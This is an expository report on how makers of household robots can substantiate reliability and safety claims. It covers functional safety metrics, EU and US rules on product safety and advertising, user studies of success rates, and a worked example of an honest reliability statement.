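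Trials of the whole robot could hardly replace this calculation, because showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours would take about 3 million hours without such a failure. For comparison, Figure's test in 30 homes lasted perhaps 35 hours.

PFH also can't be compared with a task failure rate, because it only covers failures of safety functions, such as the emergency stop. In the A/B/C example, the average household gives the robot ten tasks a day and sees 0.075 failures. If the ten tasks take an hour in total, that is 75,000 times the limit for level d, but a failure may be a dropped sock while the emergency stop works. A robot may also finish every task for a month with a broken emergency stop. It may also create a hazard while every safety function works, for example by putting a pan of hot oil within a toddler's reach.

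The separation no longer holds if the safety function is learned. Suppose a neural network detects people and stops the arm, and somebody steps into the arm's path once an hour. The network misses one person in a million in bright rooms and one in a thousand in dim rooms. If 2% of these encounters are in dim rooms, the function fails about once in 48,000 hours. If 10% are, it fails about once in 10,000 hours. The hardware is the same in both cases, so a PFH calculated from components would not reflect the difference. Whether the function meets its reliability target then depends on the unknown distribution of homes.

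The Machinery Regulation requires specific conformity assessment procedures for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for safety functions. One of its reasons for listing a category of system is uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment. It is unclear whether the wording covers a network that learns in the factory and then stays fixed. A manufacturer can avoid much of the problem by putting a simple force and speed limiter between the learned policy and the motors, since the limiter works the same way in every home.

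### Five sentences for an assessor

A manufacturer might put any of the following sentences in its technical file. "Fails" here means a harmful failure.

| Sentence | What the manufacturer should disclose | What the sentence can support |
|---|---|---|
| "No failures found in N tests" | The allowed scenes, how it chose the tests, the definition of harm, the software version | Identifying hazards, as a record of the search. Reducing risk, if the tests repeat a scene that used to cause harm |
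| "Fails in these scenes" | The search method and budget, how often each failure recurs, how severe it is | Identifying hazards |
| "Fails in under x% of trials" | How it chose the homes, who refused, trials and results for each home, the confidence level | Estimating a risk in homes like those tested |
| "Under x% for every distribution within this set" | The set, the reason for its size, results by type of home, scenes left out | Estimating a risk when customers' homes differ from those tested |
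| "Under x% in 95% of homes" | The population of homes, refusals, the assumed shape of the variation, anything known about the other 5% | Estimating the risk to individual households |

None of these sentences meets a reliability target for a safety function, because they describe the whole robot and count trials instead of hours.

A sceptical assessor can undermine the statement "no failures found in N tests" by finding a single failure in the allowed scenes. The statement would still be true, but readers would naturally take it to mean that the robot is safe in those scenes, which would be false. The assessor can also ask how the manufacturer chose the tests, because the rule of three doesn't apply to a guided search.

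The statement "fails in these scenes" is the hardest to refute. The assessor can rerun the scenes, and the statement holds if the failures recur and the scenes could occur in a home. The assessor can still challenge the list's completeness by finding a hazard it omits.

Such a list has legal consequences. Once a manufacturer knows that its robot knocks children over in narrow hallways, it has to act, and in the United States it may have to report the problem. Ignorance is a poor defence under the Product Liability Directive, even though these duties might tempt a manufacturer not to search. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but proving that it didn't know about the defect itself is not enough. Researchers have published search methods that find failures in a few hundred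 simulated trials, so a company that never ran one would probably struggle to use the defence. The test also applies while the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, for instance through software updates, so later discoveries may count.

An assessor can dispute the claim "fails in under x% of trials" without running a trial, by questioning the mix of homes. In the A/B/C example, changing only the mix of home types tripled the average. For rare harm, the assessor can also object that the manufacturer tested too few homes. The claim also does little to defend the manufacturer in a liability case, because someone injured in a type C home can reply that dim rooms and dogs are foreseeable, whatever the average is.

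The sentence about every distribution in a set states what the plain percentage assumes. An assessor can refute its relevance by showing that a realistic population lies outside the set, for example with a survey that finds more type C homes than the set allows, or by naming a type of home that the set leaves out. Of the five sentences, this one comes closest to the legal idea of foreseeable conditions, because the manufacturer has to say which conditions it considered and how common it allowed them to be. It suits moderate risks better than rare ones. To support a rate of one failure per million hours with a ratio cap of 2, a tester would need to show half that rate under the reference distribution, which takes about 6 million hours without a failure.

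"Under x% in 95% of homes" sets no limit on the failure rate in the other 5%. The robot in the A/B/C example fails in a fifth of its tasks in type C homes, yet "1% or less in 95% of homes" would be true of it. If the excluded homes are mostly those with small children, the statement leaves out the people whom assessors must consider in particular under the General Product Safety Regulation.

It also takes a great deal of testing. Suppose a tester runs 299 trials in each randomly chosen home and sees no failure anywhere. A home with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. If such homes made up 5% of the population, the chance that H homes all pass would be at most

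(1 − 0.05 × 0.95)ᴴ

which falls below 5% at H = 62. The tester needs about 18,500 flawless trials to claim "under 1% in 95% of homes" without assuming a shape for the variation. A hierarchical model needs fewer, but then the assessor can dispute the shape.

The strongest technical file would list the failing scenes, include repeated trials that show what each repair achieved, and give a bound over a stated set for the remaining risks. A declaration of conformity alone is weaker evidence. According to INRS's *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), companies are already selling autonomous machines they have declared compliant, although the technology isn't fully mature and the machines differ in how well safety is built in.

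### What driverless cars have that household robots lack

No maker of household robots can make the kind of statement that Waymo can make about its driverless taxis in American cities. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

That statement doesn't need a model of P. The cars met streets, weather and pedestrians as often as these occurred on their own routes, so the record is a very large sample of real use. Exposure is naturally measured in miles, and human drivers provide a benchmark because their crashes already appear in public and insurance records. For a type of event that never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one event per 90 million miles if miles were independent.

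Household robots lack both the operating hours and a human benchmark. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, all intended for commercial and professional work. Many current applications still need a person to control the robot remotely. If all 7,000 had worked unaided in homes for an hour a day, they would have accumulated about 2.6 million hours in a year. If no one was injured in that time, the record would just about support a claim of one injury per 850,000 hours, provided that every robot ran the same software and the risk was spread evenly. There would be no human rate to compare it with, because nobody records how often people injure themselves or others per hour of tidying.

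Waymo's record covers only the places where its cars have driven, so a new city with icy roads would raise the same problem as a new group of homes. An average over all miles can also hide a dangerous junction. But roads are public and fairly standardised, while homes are private and their owners can rearrange them at any time.

### Should safety rules use the worst case?

The first argument for a worst-case rule is that some people at risk, such as a visiting child, haven't agreed to live with the robot and gain nothing from a low average failure rate across other people's homes. The manufacturer, however, can redesign the robot or restrict its use. The General Product Safety Regulation also requires authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which allows them to act before the evidence of harm is complete. When P is unknown, a rule that holds in every foreseeable home avoids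 a dispute over the share of each type of home, which neither side could settle.

Taken literally, such a rule would ban every robot, since each one fails somewhere. It would also ban kitchen knives and stepladders. Banning a robot can also lead to injuries. For example, a robot might injure someone once in 100,000 tasks in the worst foreseeable home, while a resident without a robot climbs on a chair to do the same tasks and falls once in 20,000. If the limit were one injury in a million tasks, the robot would be banned and the resident would keep climbing on the chair, despite the higher risk.

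A strict numerical limit is also circular, because the manufacturer may not sell the robot until it has shown a tiny rate of harm, and it can't show that rate without millions of hours of use in homes. A limited release is one solution. If a thousand randomly chosen homes used the robot for an hour a day for a year without harm, the upper bound would fall to about one injury per 120,000 hours, assuming the risk is spread evenly. If the risk is instead concentrated in a few homes where the robot would certainly do harm within the year, the same result would imply that such homes make up less than 0.3% of the total.

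European law allows the minimum risks compatible with a product's use, so it doesn't impose a pure worst-case rule. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a product isn't dangerous merely because a safer one is available. Authorities must therefore decide which risks are acceptable, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of harm. A worst-case rule is reasonable where the manufacturer can enforce it physically. For example, a force limiter can keep the arm below a given force in a type C home as well as in a type A home. No such device exists for harms that depend on judgement, such as where to put down a hot pan, so a bound over a defended set is the most a manufacturer can offer.

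Restricting where the robot works can lower the worst-case failure rate without a ban, but only if the restriction holds in practice. Suppose failures in the A/B/C example are harmful and the rule allows a failure rate of at most 1% in every type of home. The robot meets the rule in types A and B, but fails 20% of the time in type C. A warning in the manual won't help much, because ignoring it is foreseeable misuse. If an automatic block stops the robot from starting when it detects dim light, narrow gaps and dogs, the block has to work in at least 95% of type C tasks, because a 20% failure rate in the other 5% gives 1% overall. The block is then a safety function, and the manufacturer has to show how reliably it works in type C homes.

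## Which statements help a buyer

A household thinking of buying a robot wants to know how often it will fail in their home. They can't learn this from the average failure rate. In the A/B/C example, the average is 0.75%, but each household's rate is 0.1%, 1% or 20%.

Giving a predicted range for a new home, such as the 23% to 89% in the invented 30-home test, is more honest, but buyers still can't tell which end of the range their home is near. To find out, they need to know which features make a home difficult for the robot, or try the robot at home and update the estimate with the results.

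### Buyers with one home and buyers with many

The average is much more useful to an organisation with many homes. Suppose a landlord puts the robot in 200 homes that resemble a random sample of the population. The landlord will usually have between one and eight type C homes, so the average failure rate across its homes will be between about 0.5% and 1.1%. It can use that range to budget for repairs.

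A landlord's homes may not resemble a random sample, since flats in one block often share the same narrow hallways. But the landlord can inspect them to find its mix of types. If 60% of its flats are type A, 25% type B and 15% type C, the robot's average failure rate across them is 3.3%. The landlord can calculate this only if the manufacturer publishes a failure rate for each type.

Type C flats would account for about 90% of that landlord's failures. A care provider has a duty to each resident, so it should also look at the share of flats the robot serves worst and perhaps keep it out of them. An insurer can set its total premiums from the average rate of damage, but it needs the rate for each type of home to decide whom to charge more.

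### How people read success rates and failure descriptions

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training interpret published test results. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. Each participant said whether they would want a robot to do each of 16 household tasks in their home, such as moving a pot from the stove to the sink.

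The results came from real evaluations of three robot models. For each task, participants saw some, all or none of four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate
- a description of its most likely failure
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a description of a past failure on a similar task

The "estimates" were real test results for the task. After answering questions, participants watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate.

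Each kind of information made participants feel better able to assess the robot, and success rates had a larger effect than failure descriptions. Participants were also more comfortable with the robot when its success rate was high, but failure descriptions didn't make them more comfortable, and the amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in comfort. That seems reasonable, because learning that a robot drops pan lids gives a buyer no reason to feel more at ease. Still, 63% of participants called the estimated failure useful, compared with 79% for the estimated success rate.

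A statement can make buyers feel informed without helping them predict well. Only the estimated success rate improved participants' predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, and predicting success whenever the displayed rate was above half would have been right about 76% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to participants, because the researchers counted a neutral answer as predicting failure. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, the displayed rate averaged only about 76%, so the robot would still fail about one time in four.

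The researchers also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. Most of them found all four kinds of information useful. Their worries included damage, and one participant imagined a can falling on their ceramic tile floor.

The study leaves open the most important questions for a buyer. It didn't show participants a range across homes or a margin of error, even though 11 of the 16 success rates came from only five trials. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. The failure descriptions covered the most likely failure. The researchers recommend also publishing the worst one, but they didn't test how people respond to that information. No participant bought or lived with a robot.

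### Failure rates by condition

Participants also asked how the robot copes with different surroundings. A manufacturer can answer by publishing a failure rate for each condition that a household can recognise, such as daylight or lamplight, a clear or cluttered worktop, and the height of the table. The buyer then weights these rates by how often each condition occurs at home:

failure rate in this home ≈ Σ s_c · r_c

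where r_c is the published failure rate in condition c, and s_c is the share of the robot's tasks that the household expects to give it in that condition. The shares describe the base distribution for one home, and a household has a fair idea of its own.

Suppose a manufacturer publishes these invented failure rates for clearing dishes:

| | Clear worktop | Cluttered worktop |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2% | 6% |
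| Lamplight | 5% | Not tested |

A household expects 30% of its tasks to be in daylight on a clear worktop, 20% in daylight on a cluttered one, 10% in lamplight on a clear one, and 40% in lamplight on a cluttered one. The first three conditions contribute 2.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Nobody tested the robot in the fourth, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 42.3%. If the effects of lamplight and clutter are additive, the robot fails at 9% of tasks in the fourth condition and the overall rate is 5.9%.

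In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a robot arm's performance across many such combinations. The arm's tasks were to pick up a block, set a cup upright, and put a block in a lidded pot. The team varied the table's height (three settings), the camera's position (three settings) and the object's position (121 squares on the table, of which the arm could reach 86 to 93). The 2,331 trials took about a minute each, or 39 hours in total.

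They then used these results to check whether a tester could get a similar map from far fewer trials:

1. Run 30 trials in randomly chosen combinations and score how far the robot gets, for example from 0 to 6 for the pot task.
2. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the score for every combination and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Run the next trial where the result should teach the model most.
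4. Refit the model and repeat, up to 100 trials.

The team simulated this procedure by looking up each result in their records. It typically took 60 to 80 trials to match the best accuracy of 100 random trials. At a minute per trial, that saves less than an hour per task. Using a surrogate instead of testing every combination saves much more, because the full set took 723 to 804 trials per task. However, the surrogate's predictions never became exact.

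The object's position affected performance most, followed by the camera's position and then the table height. This ranking depends on how much the team changed each one. They moved the camera by about 2.5 feet but changed the table height by only an inch.

They also found that when they changed two factors to settings absent from the training data, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. If that were always true, a manufacturer could fill in the missing cell in the dishes table by addition. But results from a follow-up experiment on the pot task show that it isn't:

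| Average score out of 6 | Camera behind the scene | Camera to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Table at 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Table at 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |

Lowering the table reduced the score by 0.63 points, and moving the camera reduced it by 0.23. If these effects simply added, the score with both changes would be 3.20. The actual score was 1.00, even though the training data included both heights and both camera positions.

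The failure rates of untested combinations therefore remain unknown. The study kept lighting constant, for example, so its map would not help a household with dim rooms. There will always be many untested combinations. With five conditions of three settings each, using the rule of three to show a failure rate below 1% in all 243 combinations would take about 1,200 hours at a minute per trial. A manufacturer should mark the combinations it hasn't tested and label any predicted rates as predictions.

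The table of rates should also state the software version. When the team retrained the policy on extra demonstrations, its average score rose, but it got worse in a few places. Rates can also differ between homes with the same lighting and clutter, so each cell should give the range across homes as well as the average.

### What US advertisers must be able to prove

A manufacturer that advertises a success rate needs evidence for it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule. The FTC (1984) reaffirmed in a policy statement that a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. Later tests don't excuse a company that had no evidence at the time. If a company advertises that "tests prove" a claim, it must have tests that do. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the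 cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable.

The rule covers implied claims as well as stated ones. According to its guide for small businesses, the FTC considers what a typical consumer would take from the whole advert, including what it leaves out. A reader could easily take "99% reliable in the home" to cover ordinary homes, including their own. A manufacturer that has tested its robot only in tidy show homes doesn't have evidence for that claim.

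The FTC has already acted on a similar mismatch in software. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. The proposed order required the company to post a description of its evidence alongside any accuracy claim, and the same disclosure would help robot buyers.

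Adding a qualifier doesn't always prevent a misunderstanding. The FTC commissioned a study of window adverts in which one version promised savings of "up to 47%" on energy bills and another promised 47%. The American news programme Today reported that 46% of people who saw the "up to" version thought it promised 47%, compared with 58% of those who saw the other version. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2012) notes that when the advert disclosed the average saving, 13% to 22% of participants still thought that all or nearly all users would get the maximum. Under FTC policy, an interpretation can count as reasonable even if only a significant minority share it.

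The windows study is the closest evidence here on how buyers interpret a range, and it suggests that "up to 99% reliable" would mislead many of them. Small print wouldn't solve the problem, because the FTC doesn't let advertisers use it to correct a false impression. The FTC also rejects "Your results may vary" as a remedy for an atypical customer testimonial.

### The household robot standard

The European edition of IEC 62849, CENELEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2026), sets out tests for indoor robots on wheels or tracks that are up to 1.75 metres tall and 70 cm wide, with a top speed of up to 1.5 metres per second. It doesn't cover walking humanoids or cleaning robots, so it can't settle what "reliable" means for a buyer of either. European countries must adopt the standard by the end of January 2027.

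The standard's tests cover how well a robot crosses thresholds, ramps and cables, navigates, avoids obstacles, works in different lighting and uses energy. None of the listed tests involves folding a towel or picking up a cup. The standard is "neither concerned with safety nor with performance requirements", so a robot can't pass or fail it. It leaves reliability and AI to a future version.

The mobility tests are still useful for reporting by condition. If a robot can cross thresholds up to 15 mm high, a buyer can compare that limit with the door sills at home. However, iTeh's *January 2026* (2026), a summary from a company that sells standards, gives the minimum sample as three robots, tested in controlled conditions. Such a test can show whether three copies of a robot behave alike, but not how performance varies between homes.

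### Rewriting "99% reliable in the home"

Roboticists interviewed for *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) put reliability in warehouse picking above 99%. A warehouse operator can arrange the building around the robot, but a home changes when the household buys new pans or moves the furniture. For comparison, Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its tasks in 30 homes.

A buyer also can't tell from "99% reliable" whether the robot succeeds with 99% of items or 99% of whole jobs, or whether the figure includes jobs that a remote operator finished.

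Suppose a manufacturer runs 5,000 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The robot completes 4,550 of them alone, a remote operator rescues 400, and 50 fail. The manufacturer could get 99% by adding the first two numbers. A defensible version of the claim, with all the details invented, would be:

> Our robot loaded the dishwasher without help in 91% of attempts, on average, across 100 homes. We estimate that it succeeds in 70% of attempts in the hardest tenth of homes. We chose 125 households at random from our customers in Ohio who don't own a dog, and 100 took part. The robot made 50 attempts in each home, using software version 4.1. An attempt failed if the robot left a dish behind, took more than 20 minutes, broke something or needed help from anyone. A remote operator finished the job in 8% of attempts. The robot broke something in 15 attempts, in six homes.

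The range between homes appears next to the average because many readers won't read any further. The 70% should come from a hierarchical model rather than the raw results of the worst ten homes. The number of refusals lets a sceptical reader work out that the average across all 125 households could be anywhere from 73% to 93%, before accounting for sampling error. A household with a dog can see that the test didn't cover homes like theirs.

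It is unclear whether buyers would understand this version, but a manufacturer could test this cheaply by copying the windows study. It would show each claim to a different group and ask each person how often they would expect the robot to fail in their own home.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. Participants in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues were more comfortable with robots that had higher success rates, so a company that advertises 91% may lose customers to a rival that counts tasks completed with remote help as successes and advertises 99%. Honest manufacturers would be better off if every company had to count these tasks the same way, which IEC 62849 doesn't yet require.
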